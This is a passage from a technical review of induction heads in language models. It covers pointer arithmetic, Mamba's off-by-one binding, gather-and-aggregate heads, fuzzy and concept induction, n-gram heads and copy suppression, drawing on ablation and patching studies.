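The causal role of induction heads differs between in-context learning abilities, and the evidence for it is strongest for verbatim copying. In several models, removing one or a few induction heads clearly impairs copying. In models where this has no clear effect, such as the larger GPT-2 models, removing a wider group of connected heads impairs copying.

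Induction heads also help models benefit from long contexts, and their contribution grows with the length of the text. However, function-vector heads mattered more at every position in Kapl and colleagues' ordinary model, so this growth is not evidence that induction heads provide most of the benefit in large models.

Induction heads can matter a great deal for few-shot learning when the model has to choose between labels in the prompt. Across a wider range of tasks, function-vector heads account for most few-shot performance in models with more than a billion parameters. The thesis that induction heads produce most in-context learning therefore fails for few-shot accuracy in the larger models that Yin and Steinhardt tested. When in-context learning is measured by loss, the thesis remains well supported only for small models without MLPs. The largest model in which any of these studies removed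 induction heads has 20 billion parameters, so the role of these heads in today's leading models is untested.

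## Other mechanisms that carry out the same rule

A model can follow the induction rule without the standard induction circuit. Some transformers seem to use a different pair of heads, and state-space models such as Mamba follow the rule without any attention heads.

### Pointer arithmetic in GPT-2

Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a different mechanism, which they call pointer arithmetic. An earlier head, known as a duplicate-token head, finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position. The induction head then attends to the position after that one. It forms its query from the earlier head's output (Q-composition), whereas the standard circuit uses K-composition.

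On the sequence "A B C A", the two circuits work as follows:

| | Standard circuit | Pointer arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Where the earlier head does its work | At position 2, attending to position 1 | At position 4, attending to position 1 |
| What it copies | The token A | The position, 1 |
| Induction head's query at position 4 | The token A | Position 1, shifted to 2 |
| Induction head's key at position 2 | The previous token, A | The position, 2 |
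| Result | Attends to B and copies it | Attends to B and copies it |

Both induction heads would pass the behavioural test, but ablation could distinguish them. Removing the previous-token head disables the standard circuit but not pointer arithmetic, and removing the duplicate-token head does the reverse.

The shift by one place is easy if the model encodes positions suitably. Suppose that two of the numbers in the vector for position *p* are cos ω*p* and sin ω*p*. Rotating this pair by the angle ω gives the pair for the next position:

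$$\begin{pmatrix} \cos\omega & -\sin\omega \\ \sin\omega & \cos\omega \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} \cos\omega p \\ \sin\omega p \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\omega(p+1) \\ \sin\omega(p+1) \end{pmatrix}$$

The same matrix works for every *p*, so a head can store it in its weights. The dot product of the rotated pair with the pair for position *j* is cos ω(*p* + 1 − *j*), which is highest at *j* = *p* + 1. Each pair repeats every 2π/ω positions, so a long context needs several pairs with different values of ω. GPT-2 learns its position vectors instead of using this formula, so its heads would have to learn an approximate shift.

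Pointer arithmetic depends on how a model represents position. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding, which puts the position in the residual stream, where a head can copy it. The models that Olsson and colleagues trained do not add position to the stream, so the mechanism is unavailable to them. Rotary encoding, which Pythia, Llama and many other recent models use, creates the same obstacle because it rotates the queries and keys inside each head but not the values. A model with rotary encoding could still work out positions for itself and write them into the stream.

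The two circuits should also differ when a token has occurred several times. Suppose a perfect match scores 10 and A has occurred five times before. In the standard circuit, each of the five tokens that followed an A scores 10. In the simplest form of pointer arithmetic, the duplicate-token head averages the five positions, so each following token scores only about 2 and is much harder to pick out from a long context. This difference would not show up in a test where each token has only one earlier copy.

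There is little evidence for pointer arithmetic. Olsson and colleagues describe it in a paragraph, without measurements. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studied how GPT-2 small works out which of two people in a sentence receives something. It found two duplicate-token heads but did not check whether they copy positions. It also found induction heads that rely on previous-token heads through K-composition, so GPT-2 small seems to have the standard circuit. Neither study measured how much any GPT-2 model relies on pointer arithmetic.

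*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) rewrites CMR, a mathematical model of human episodic memory, as an induction head that uses Q-composition. The correspondence is between two sets of equations, so it is not evidence that brains and transformers share a circuit.

Some models use both kinds of composition at once. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) studied masked diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in hidden tokens and can attend both forwards and backwards. If the text contains "A B" and later "A" followed by a hidden token, the model has to predict B at the hidden position. In the standard circuit, the query comes from the current token, which is hidden here. A first-layer head therefore copies the neighbouring A into the hidden position, where it helps form the query, and also copies the earlier A into the position of B,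 where it helps form the key. Other heads do the same with the *next* token. This circuit is close to the standard one, and the training task explains the extra step of copying a token into the hidden position.

### How Mamba binds neighbouring tokens

A state-space model has a state of fixed size, which it updates at every token. It cannot look back at individual tokens, so whatever it needs later must already be in that state. To follow the induction rule, it has to store that B followed A before it is clear whether A will appear again.

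A simplified version shows how this could work. Let the state be a matrix *S*, and let each token write a value vector *v* under a key vector *k*. The model later reads the state with a query *q*:

$$S_i = S_{i-1} + v_i k_i^\top, \qquad y_i = S_i q_i$$

If the value, key and query all come from the current token alone, reading with A just returns A. If the key comes from the *preceding* token instead, with the tokens as one-hot vectors *x*, the result is

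$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} x_j \,(x_{j-1}^\top x_i)$$

This adds up the tokens that followed each earlier copy of the current token, which is the induction rule with counts. The matrix needs an entry for every pair of tokens, but a real model's state is far smaller, so stored pairs interfere with each other.

In each Mamba layer, a short convolution before the state provides access to the preceding token. By default, it replaces the vector at each position with a weighted mix of that vector and the three before it. This combines information from neighbouring tokens before it enters the state, much as smeared keys do in a transformer. Mamba's actual update also decays old information by an amount that depends on the current input.

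In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) traced this process in a 24-layer, 130-million-parameter Mamba model. On sequences of the form "A B … A", they replaced the signals on chosen paths with signals from a corrupted sequence to see which replacements lowered the logit of B. Replacing the state in layer 17 just before the second A had the largest effect. Replacing the state in layer 20 had a smaller effect, and doing so in most other layers had almost none.

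Wang and colleagues then looked for where the information entered the layer 17 state. The standard transformer circuit records A at the position of B, but in Mamba the important position was the token after B, where the convolution combined information from A and B. They call this the off-by-one motif. The convolution could have combined A and B at the position of B, and they do not know why it does so one token later.

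Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm, though they describe their comparison of the circuits as qualitative. They also used sparse autoencoders (networks that split activations into more interpretable parts) to extract features from Mamba and Pythia 160M, then matched each Pythia feature with the most strongly correlated Mamba feature. The correlation averaged 0.74, compared with 0.76 when they matched Pythia with another Pythia model trained from a different random start, so changing the architecture made little difference to the features. Pythia and this Mamba model have the same training data and tokenizer, which may explain much of the similarity.

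### From direct retrieval to induction

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, at first reached a different conclusion about Mamba. They trained small models of several designs on associative recall, where the model sees a list of pairs and then must complete one of them. For example, the answer after "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C" is 3. Each sequence had 32 pairs, drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens.

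To find out where a model stores the link between C and 3, they replaced the first C with another token, which left the model with almost no chance of answering correctly. They then restored the original signal at one position, between the first layer and the second, and checked whether the right answer came back. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer for models with a width of 256:

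| Model | Intact | First C replaced | Restored at the first C | Restored at the 3 | Restored at the final C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 8.3% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 84.7% |
| Hyena | 29.9% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 29.9% |

The transformer had recorded C at the position of the 3 by the end of its first layer, as the standard circuit requires. Based, an architecture that alternates short convolutions with linear attention, behaved the same way. In Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena, the relevant information had already reached the final C by the end of the first layer. Arora and colleagues called this direct retrieval because a single layer seemed to do the whole task.

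This test can misclassify a circuit. In a transformer with pointer arithmetic, the first layer would write the position of the first C into the final C, so restoring the final C would bring the answer back. This result would look like direct retrieval, although the model still needs its second layer to find the 3.

Mamba's result also looked different once Arora and colleagues looked inside a layer. Mamba failed to learn the task if they removed the convolution or shortened its window to one token, but a window of two raised accuracy sharply. They then repeated the restoration test on the convolution's output. Of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to any real degree, nine had used the first layer to move the information about C to the token *after* the 3, and only one had moved it to the 3 itself.

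Arora and colleagues therefore revised their interpretation and argue that Mamba does perform induction, because it first joins C to 3 and then looks the pair up. Both steps happen within one layer, the first in the convolution and the second in the state. Nine of their models also show the off-by-one pattern that Wang and colleagues had found in a model trained on ordinary text. The pattern therefore seems to be a real tendency of Mamba but not a requirement, since a window of two tokens cannot reach from the token after the 3 back to the C.

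In ordinary language, paired words are often not adjacent. In "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", the answer is "John", and any number of words could separate the name from the food. Arora and colleagues built a task like this, called associative treecall, in which a random grammar generates the text and the distance between related tokens varies. Mamba performed best on this task. Without its convolution, it could still learn the task, giving the correct answer a probability of 93.4% at a width of 256, but it switched to a two-layer mechanism. The first layer stored the association at the answer token and the second retrieved it, as in a transformer. The same architecture can therefore learn either mechanism, depending on the task and which components it has.

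### Learning to recall with one layer

Researchers disagree about whether Mamba needs the convolution for ordinary associative recall. In *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) removed it from a one-layer Mamba, and accuracy fell only from 99% to 98% on a version of the task that asks about several pairs in each sequence. They also found that Mamba learns recall only within a narrow range of learning rates, which they searched more finely than earlier work had. Arora and colleagues' models may therefore have failed because they were hard to train, rather than because recall requires a convolution. Okpekpe and Orvieto attribute the ability to the recurrent part of the layer, but they did not trace how it joins the two halves of a pair.

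A one-layer transformer scored 2% without a convolution and 99% with one before its queries, keys and values. Applying the convolution to only the keys or only the values worked equally well. The standard account predicts the result for keys, but the result for values is harder to explain that way because the keys still lack information about the preceding token. The head may attend to the earlier copy of the current token's neighbour and read out a mixture, but the experiment did not test this.

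The training curves also differed between architectures. Okpekpe and Orvieto trained one-layer models on sequences of 256 tokens with 16 pairs. Hyena, which mixes tokens with long convolutions, learned smoothly, its accuracy rising as its loss fell. Attention had a sudden bump in its loss, like the one that accompanies induction heads in deeper transformers, but its accuracy barely changed. Mamba's loss also had a bump, and the model went on to solve the task.

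Okpekpe and Orvieto suggest that induction heads start to form in the one-layer transformer but that the model cannot use them. They inferred this from the loss curve and did not look for the heads. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to guess among the 16 answers in the sequence. Uniform guessing over about 8,000 tokens gives a loss of 9.0 nats. Guessing among 16 gives 2.8 nats but is right only about 6% of the time, so the loss could fall sharply with little gain in accuracy. Under either explanation, a bump in the loss does not establish that a working induction circuit has formed. Hyena's smooth curve shows that a model can learn recall without a bump.

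### Gather-and-aggregate heads

Small models trained on artificial tasks may not work like large language models. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) studied retrieval in pretrained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including the transformer Llama-3.1-8B, two state-space models and a hybrid with both attention and state-space layers.

They found that all of these models retrieve information in two stages, which they call gather-and-aggregate. Suppose a prompt lists entries such as "scallops:84", one per line, and ends with a question about the value of "scallops". A gather head collects the contents of each line into the newline character at the end of that line. At the end of the prompt, a later aggregate head attends to these newline characters, selects the one that matches the question and retrieves 84.

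The clearest test used MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. The model has to answer with a letter, so it must know the answer and also find the matching option in the prompt. Bick and colleagues cut Llama down to its first 16 layers plus one gather head and one aggregate head in the next two layers. This reduced model still scored 66.3%. Removing the gather head lowered its score to 24.4%, and removing the aggregate head lowered it to 25.6%, about what random guessing would give. Scores on tasks that mainly need factual knowledge stayed at 39%.

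The full model depends less on any one pair of heads. Its accuracy at looking up one of 20 entries in a list was 85.6%, which fell to 76% without the gather head and 62% without the aggregate head.

State-space models use more heads to carry out the rule. Bick and colleagues reduced each model to a few aggregate heads and measured how much of its MMLU score remained. Llama kept 98% with one head. Llamba-8B, a state-space model, kept 95% with two, and Falcon-Mamba-7B, another, kept 86% with four. The heads in the state-space models had blurrier patterns, with some of their weight on tokens next to the right one. Falcon-Mamba is the more independent case, because Llamba was trained to imitate Llama layer by layer and its heads formed in the same layers as Llama's.

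In a hybrid model, attention layers take over the aggregate stage. Zamba2-7B has about six Mamba layers for every attention layer. When Bick and colleagues disabled aggregation in nine of its attention heads and left all the Mamba layers intact, accuracy on MMLU fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, a loss of about three quarters of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on the knowledge tasks stayed at about 70%.

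They had picked those nine heads for their importance to MMLU. When they instead disabled heads in order of importance for looking up entries in a list, disabling ten lowered the MMLU score only from 65.1% to 63.0%, and disabling 50 lowered it to 37.7%. Retrieval in Zamba2 therefore relies on attention, but different tasks seem to depend on somewhat different heads.

The three researchers later used this concentration to build more efficient models. In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) replaced most attention heads in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with recurrent components. The new model reached 95% of the original's average score on retrieval-heavy tasks when it kept the ten most important of the 512 heads, compared with 49% when it kept none.

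Like induction, gather-and-aggregate first uses one component to join related tokens locally, then a later component to find the result by its content. Storing the pair at the newline also resembles Mamba's off-by-one pattern, because the newline comes just after the pair.

However, a previous-token head copies one token from a fixed distance, while a gather head summarises a whole segment of variable length. An induction head copies the token it attends to, whereas an aggregate head attends to a newline and reads out what the gather head stored there, not the newline itself. In a multiple-choice question, the correct option also doesn't have to repeat any word from the question, so the match has to depend on meaning.

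An aggregate head could score close to zero on prefix matching even if it is essential for retrieval, because it attends to newlines and the test's random tokens have no lines or answer options to gather. Bick and colleagues consider gather-and-aggregate's role in copying an open question.

They also thought their results conflicted with those of Arora and colleagues, whom they cite as finding direct retrieval in state-space models. They attributed the conflict to the artificial tasks and shallow models. The revised reading removes most of the conflict, since both groups now describe local joining followed by lookup in Mamba.

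### Choosing between the wiring and the scheme

These findings mean that the motif must be defined either as the standard two-head wiring or as the abstract scheme of binding each token to its predecessor and then looking up by content.

Defining the motif by its wiring predicts which heads a model has, how their weights connect and what removing the previous-token head should do. Researchers can check each prediction, and a model may not match it. This definition is also the closest to Shen-Orr and colleagues' definition of a motif, but it excludes Mamba, pointer arithmetic and one-layer transformers with a convolution.

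The abstract scheme covers more cases. It appears in both transformers, which use attention, and Mamba, which uses a convolution and a fixed-size state. Finding it in Mamba is better evidence that the task favours the scheme than finding it in another transformer would be, because Mamba has less in common with a transformer. The scheme also explains why a convolution can replace an attention layer, and it predicts that a model that can't combine neighbouring tokens before the lookup will struggle. It doesn't predict which components will carry it out, how many layers they need, or where a head will attend, so it gives researchers much less guidance on what to look for or remove.

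Broad schemes are also hard to refute, because any model that completes "C" with "3" must connect the two somehow and use the final C to find the connection. Arora and colleagues first counted a model as performing induction only if it stored the C at the 3, and later also accepted storage at the next token. The change is reasonable, but with enough changes like it, "induction" would describe every successful solution. Their treecall task loosens the scheme further, because the tokens to bind may be far apart.

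Pointer arithmetic does not fit even the abstract scheme, because it never binds B to A. The induction rule requires a match by content and a step of one position. The standard circuit takes the step first, by copying A forward to B, and then matches, while pointer arithmetic does these in the opposite order. A definition broad enough to include both orders would mean little more than that the model follows the induction rule.

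Biologists who define motifs by their connections would treat these as different circuits with the same function, like the feed-forward loops and diamonds that both evolved to filter signals in Xiong and colleagues' simulations. On that view, the need to copy explains why models learn the induction rule, and the architecture helps explain which circuit they use.

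## Induction heads that do more than copy, or do the opposite

Different circuits can follow the same rule, and heads with the same attention pattern can do different things. Some heads that pass the induction test on random tokens also translate or recognise patterns in more meaningful text. Others find the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and make the model less likely to predict it.

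### Three heads in one model

Olsson and colleagues picked out three heads from their 13-billion-parameter model, which has 40 layers. All three match prefixes on random tokens:

| Head | Layer | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 7 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 8 or 26 (their table and text differ) | 0.69 | 0.94 |

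Given the same passage in several languages, the translation head attends to the earlier word whose translation comes next. Word order and the number of tokens per word differ between languages, so its attention jumps between positions instead of advancing one token at a time. The head does not always directly raise the logit of the right translation. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further.

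They tested the pattern-matching head on lines of two words and a number. The number depended on which of four templates the words followed, such as a month and then an animal. At the colon after "January bird", the head attended mainly to the line with "April fish", not the one with "grey bird", even though the latter also contains "bird". Across similar problems, about 65% of its attention from the colons went to the correct positions. A head that spread its attention evenly over earlier labels would put about 25% there if the templates were equally common.

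Olsson and colleagues suggest two ways one head could do both jobs. The head may run a general algorithm that amounts to literal copying when the text repeats exactly, much as translating English into English is copying. Alternatively, it may copy literally when it reads token embeddings and behave more abstractly when it reads what earlier layers have computed. They could not trace the circuits in a model this large, and three hand-picked heads are weak evidence of how common such behaviour is.

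### Matching on features

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used *HeadVis*, Anthropic's tool for exploring what attention heads do across ordinary text, to examine a head of this kind in the company's Claude Haiku 3.5 model. The head attended from the word "gleam" in a poem to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" had not occurred before, so the literal induction rule made no prediction, but the head had matched the rhyme.

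The explanation relies on features, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to recognisable properties, such as "this word ends in an *ee* sound". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, had introduced a way to explain attention in terms of features. Suppose the vector at the current position is roughly a sum of features *f<sub>i</sub>* with strengths *a<sub>i</sub>*, and the vector at an earlier position is a sum of features with strengths *b<sub>j</sub>*. The attention score then splits into one term for each pair of features:

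$$s \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, f_i^\top W_{QK} f_j$$

In a literal induction head, the largest term pairs "the current token is X" with "the token before this one was X". In the rhyming head, the largest term paired an *ea* sound at the end of a line with "line break after an *ee* sound". The key still describes what came before the attended token, but by sound instead of identity.

On the output side, the head copied literally, reading a line break and raising the probability of a line break. Luger and colleagues conclude that the fuzziness is entirely in the matching. They also found heads that match opposites, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", the first items of different lists, and words across languages.

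In Haiku, literal copying was most common among induction heads in early layers, and fuzzier matching was most common in middle layers. This makes sense if fuzzy matching needs features that earlier layers compute. The three heads that Olsson and colleagues describe don't follow this order, since the translation head comes 14 layers before the literal copying head, but three heads are too few to establish a trend.

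The usual scores can miss fuzzy induction. Luger and colleagues measure attention to the token after a literal match in ordinary text, and note that this score does not track fuzzy matches. The standard test on random tokens also misses them, because random tokens have no rhymes or translations to match.

### Heads with several behaviours

Luger and colleagues found more generally that a narrow test rarely predicts what a head does across all of a model's data. One head in Haiku was already known to help work out the length of a line of text by attending from each line break to the previous one. They found that it also joins the pieces of long words, attending from "ability" back to "interpret", and the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776".

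The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs, so they are probably unrelated functions that share a head. Even a behaviour that looks simple can have unexpected limits. The head attended strongly for years from 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones, and its attention patterns and features had given no sign of this cut-off.

Another head, known for choosing answers to multiple-choice questions, gave the opposite result. None of the texts that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. In the examples that Luger and colleagues examined, it found content that the model had marked as relevant and copied what was stored there, much as an induction head does. The features for "correct answer" and for other kinds of relevant content were nearly unrelated in the residual stream, but the head's key weights mapped them close together. The researchers'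 best guess is that the head has a single, very general behaviour, but they haven't surveyed it systematically.

A third head shows that the attended token can be misleading. In a text about Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". An earlier head had written Zambian features into the position of "a", and the later head used them in its keys. This is K-composition, as in the standard induction circuit, but the later head seems to respond to a mismatch between places instead of a match. Changing "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08.

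A high prefix-matching score is therefore weak evidence about what a head mainly does in ordinary text. Researchers can now check this in many more models, because *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced a public version of HeadVis that covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

### Copying tokens and copying words

Different heads can also handle literal copying and copying by meaning. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* calls those that copy literally token induction heads and those that copy by meaning concept induction heads. Its title comes from a theory of reading in which people can either sound out a word or recognise it whole. Some patients with brain damage lose the first ability and read "canary" as "parrot".

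The researchers identified concept heads by their effect on a token that is still one step away. A model may split the word "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt contains random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens followed by "w". A corrupted version replaces the first half with other random tokens, which leaves no "waxwing" to copy. The researchers then take a head's output from the intact prompt, at the position just before the final "w", insert it into the corrupted prompt and measure the effect on "ax":

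$$\text{ConceptCopying}(h) = \text{average of } \left[P(\text{ax} \mid \text{corrupted},\, h \text{ restored}) - P(\text{ax} \mid \text{corrupted})\right]$$

The average covers 1,024 names and other multi-token terms. At that position, a head that copies only the next token would help predict "w", so a head that helps predict "ax" probably carries the whole word. To find token heads, the researchers replaced the word with random tokens and measured the effect on the next token.

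The two kinds of head also attend to different parts of a word. When a model is about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attend to "window" and concept heads attend to "ane", by which point the model has processed the whole word. The difference is one of degree, and each of the four models tested has a few heads that seem to do both.

The main evidence comes from removing each kind of head. The models saw a list of ten words and had to continue a second list that repeated, translated or otherwise changed the first. In Llama-2-7B, the results were as follows:

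| Task | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Fails | Little effect |
| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Little effect | Accuracy falls |

This is a double dissociation, because removing each kind of head damages a task that the model can still do without the other kind. It rules out the explanation that one task is harder and so is more affected by any damage. The model can still copy English words after either removal because it can copy them with either kind of head.

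With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7B began to paraphrase. When asked to repeat a sentence that begins "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines", it wrote "I have reread my comments on his lines". Llama-3-8B rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent single line.

Evidence that concept heads work across languages comes from moving their output between prompts. The researchers took the output of 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7B was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted it while the model was translating another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to produce the Chinese word for "child". Doing the same with function-vector heads changed the output language but did not change which word was translated.

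Concept heads and token heads are less cleanly separated in OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Removing concept heads from OLMo also damaged nonsense copying, and removing token heads from Pythia also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. The researchers suggest that the two kinds of induction may still be partly fused in Pythia because it was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, while the other models were trained on at least 2 trillion. Some of OLMo's strongest concept heads had high token-copying scores earlier in training, which fits this idea, but the pattern was less clear in Pythia itself.

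### Matching longer contexts

Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, describe n-gram heads, which match several preceding tokens instead of one. They trained models on strings from randomly generated artificial languages, with a new language in each sequence. Transformers did much better than recurrent and convolutional models, and they developed heads that attend to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current short sequence. The heads' output reflects the whole distribution of those tokens. Building such heads into 340-million-parameter models cut their perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on natural text by up to 6.7%.

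N-gram heads are the easiest variant to connect with ordinary induction. When the last two symbols matter, the small transformers that Edelman and colleagues trained went on from counting pairs to counting triples, after another plateau. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, proved that a two-layer circuit can combine matches of all these lengths. One head for each of the last *k* tokens copies that token forward. A single head in the second layer then compares the current context with every earlier one, and its prediction is

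$$P(m) = \frac{\sum_{s:\,x_s = m} e^{\beta n_s}}{\sum_{s} e^{\beta n_s}}$$

Here *n<sub>s</sub>* is the number of the last *k* tokens that agree with the tokens before position *s*, and β sets how sharply the head prefers closer matches. (The full result allows a different β for each of the *k* places.)

Suppose the text so far ends in "X A". Earlier, B followed "X A" once, C followed "Y A" three times, and D followed unrelated pairs ten times.

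| β | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 21% | 71% |
| 2 | 63% | 26% | 12% |
| 4 | 94% | 5% | 0.3% |

The head uses almost only exact matches when β is large. A smaller β lets it also use partial matches, which helps when exact ones are rare. D'Angelo and colleagues found the predicted attention patterns in transformers trained on Markov chains. At least in this setting, the same wiring can therefore produce exact or approximate matching, depending on the size of the weights.

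### Relations and roles

*Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (Ren, Guo et al., 2024) uses the term "induction head" more loosely. Its semantic induction heads attend to a word and raise the probability of another word related to it in the text. If the text mentions "a nice pen" for writing, a head that attends to "pen" may raise the probability of "nice" or "writing". In a 1.8-billion-parameter model, each of seven relations, such as "part of" and "used for", appeared in 5 to 15 heads.

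Ren and colleagues select these heads by checking that each one attends strongly to one word of a related pair and that its output favours the other. They don't require the current token to resemble an earlier one, so a semantic induction head may have nothing to match, and what it does is hard to call induction in the usual sense. In a separate model, some heads began to encode relations at about the time the model learned to label examples correctly, but this is only a correlation.

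Symbolic induction heads do match something, but it is a role instead of a word. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3-70B two examples of a pattern and an incomplete third, such as "dog cup dog", "tree pen tree", "sun key". The answer is "sun", because the third word repeats the first. The model was right 95% of the time, even with arbitrary words. Yang and colleagues found three stages:

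1. Heads in early layers mark the third word of each example by its role, such as "same as the first".
2. Symbolic induction heads in the middle layers attend from the end of the prompt to those third words and predict the role of the missing word.
3. Retrieval heads in later layers find the word that has this role in the current line.

To identify the symbolic heads, the researchers used pairs of prompts in which the same word plays different roles. They moved each head's output from one prompt to the other. If the head carries the role, this pushes the model towards the answer for the other pattern. Removing the highest-scoring heads quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero.

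Most of these heads are not induction heads by the standard test. Their scores hardly correlated with prefix-matching scores (*r* = 0.13) but correlated strongly with function-vector scores (*r* = 0.82). Olsson and colleagues had found heads that both copied random tokens and matched abstract patterns, but in Llama-3-70B different heads did most of the more abstract matching.

### Lowering the probability of a repeat

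Some heads have the attention pattern of an induction head but the opposite effect. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) describes one in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

This head's wiring differs from the standard circuit, even when it attends to the same token. On the sequence "A B C A", the comparison is:

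| | Standard induction head | Copy-suppression head |
|---|---|---|
| Query at the second A | The current token, A | The model's current prediction, B |
| Key at B | The previous token, A | The token itself, B |
| Effect on B | Raises its logit | Lowers its logit |

Earlier heads have already found a match for A and predicted B, so the copy-suppression head only has to find B. This would explain why it had the strongest anti-induction score in GPT-2 small, meaning that on repeated random tokens it lowered the prediction of the token that should come next. A researcher who looked only at its attention on these sequences could easily mistake it for an induction head.

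McDougall and colleagues confirmed the mechanism from the weights. For 95.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, a prediction of the token matched its own key better than any other. When the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most in 84.7% of cases. Removing everything the head does except copy suppression preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions. However, the same procedure also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, so the 76.9% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. When they measured absolute changes in loss instead, copy suppression accounted for only 45% of the effect.

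Suppressing a repeated token helps when the model is too confident in it. Suppose the model gives "love" a probability of 50% and "war" 20%, and the head lowers the logit of "love" by 1. "Love" falls to 27% and "war" rises to 29%. If "war" is correct, the loss drops by 0.38 nats. If "love" is correct, it rises by 0.62. If *p* is how often "love" is really correct in such cases, the average saving is

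$$0.38\,(1-p) - 0.62\,p = 0.38 - p$$

The head therefore lowers the loss whenever "love" is correct less than 38% of the time, although the model had assigned it a probability of 50%. McDougall and colleagues found that this head reduces GPT-2 small's overconfidence, while most other heads increase it.

McDougall and colleagues leave open why such heads form. They may form to reduce overconfidence in general or to correct crude copying by earlier layers. They may also compensate for GPT-2's tendency to predict the current token again, which arises because the model uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them. Compensating for this tendency cannot be the whole explanation, because weaker copy suppression also occurs in Pythia, which uses separate matrices.

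The suppressing heads that remained under HAPAX may work differently. That model had few strong induction heads left to predict a repeat, so its suppressing heads may have to find the match themselves.

Copy suppression also complicates ablation. If researchers remove a head that copies a token, later heads have less to suppress, so their output changes in a way that partly makes up for the loss. In a task where GPT-2 small has to repeat a name from the sentence, two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of this compensation. The measured effect of removing an induction head could likewise understate how much the head contributes.

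### One operation or several

These variants may all perform a single operation, the nearest-neighbour lookup that Olsson and colleagues proposed, and differ only in the features they match. Alternatively, "induction head" may have become a shared name for several kinds of head.

The idea of a single operation needs a strict definition, because every attention head compares a query with keys and averages the values, which loosely makes it a similarity lookup. An induction head differs from other heads in that the key describes the context *before* the attended item, the query describes the current context in the same terms, and the output makes the attended item more likely.

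| Head | What it matches | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Literal induction | The current token with a previous token | The token that followed |
| N-gram | The last several tokens | The tokens that followed, weighted by match |
| Fuzzy induction | A feature, such as a sound | The token that followed |
| Concept induction | Not yet traced | The meaning of the next word |
| Symbolic induction | Roles in a pattern | The role of the next word |
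| Semantic induction | No match required | A word related to the attended one |
| Copy suppression | The predicted token with its earlier copy | A lower probability for that token |

N-gram heads and the rhyming head in Haiku satisfy this definition, and the single-operation reading is convincing for them because their keys carry the same kind of information as in the standard circuit. Symbolic heads follow a similar scheme but need other heads to turn the role into a word. Copy suppression heads match the wrong thing and have the opposite effect, and semantic heads need not match at all. The family therefore includes more than one kind of head, though its core members seem to share an operation.

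Concept heads are the hardest to classify. If they work by induction, the key at "ane" has to describe what came before "windowpane". A previous-token head could only supply "p", so some other component would have to carry the information across the whole word, much as gather heads summarise a segment of variable length. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* shows what concept heads do and where they attend, but not which earlier components supply their keys.

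Tracing those connections would help decide between the readings. In a head that both copies and translates, researchers could block only the information its keys receive from previous-token heads. If literal copying and translation both failed, they probably depend on the same circuit. If only literal copying failed, the head combines separate mechanisms, perhaps like the head in Haiku that joins years and measures lines.

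The features in the keys offer another test for fuzzy induction. If "after the English word for dog" and "after the French word for dog" are distinct in the residual stream but the head's key weights map them close together, the head treats them as the same match. Luger and colleagues found this convergence in the answer-selection head but not for the year features. So far, the published feature-level evidence for fuzzy induction comes mainly from one rhyming head in one model.
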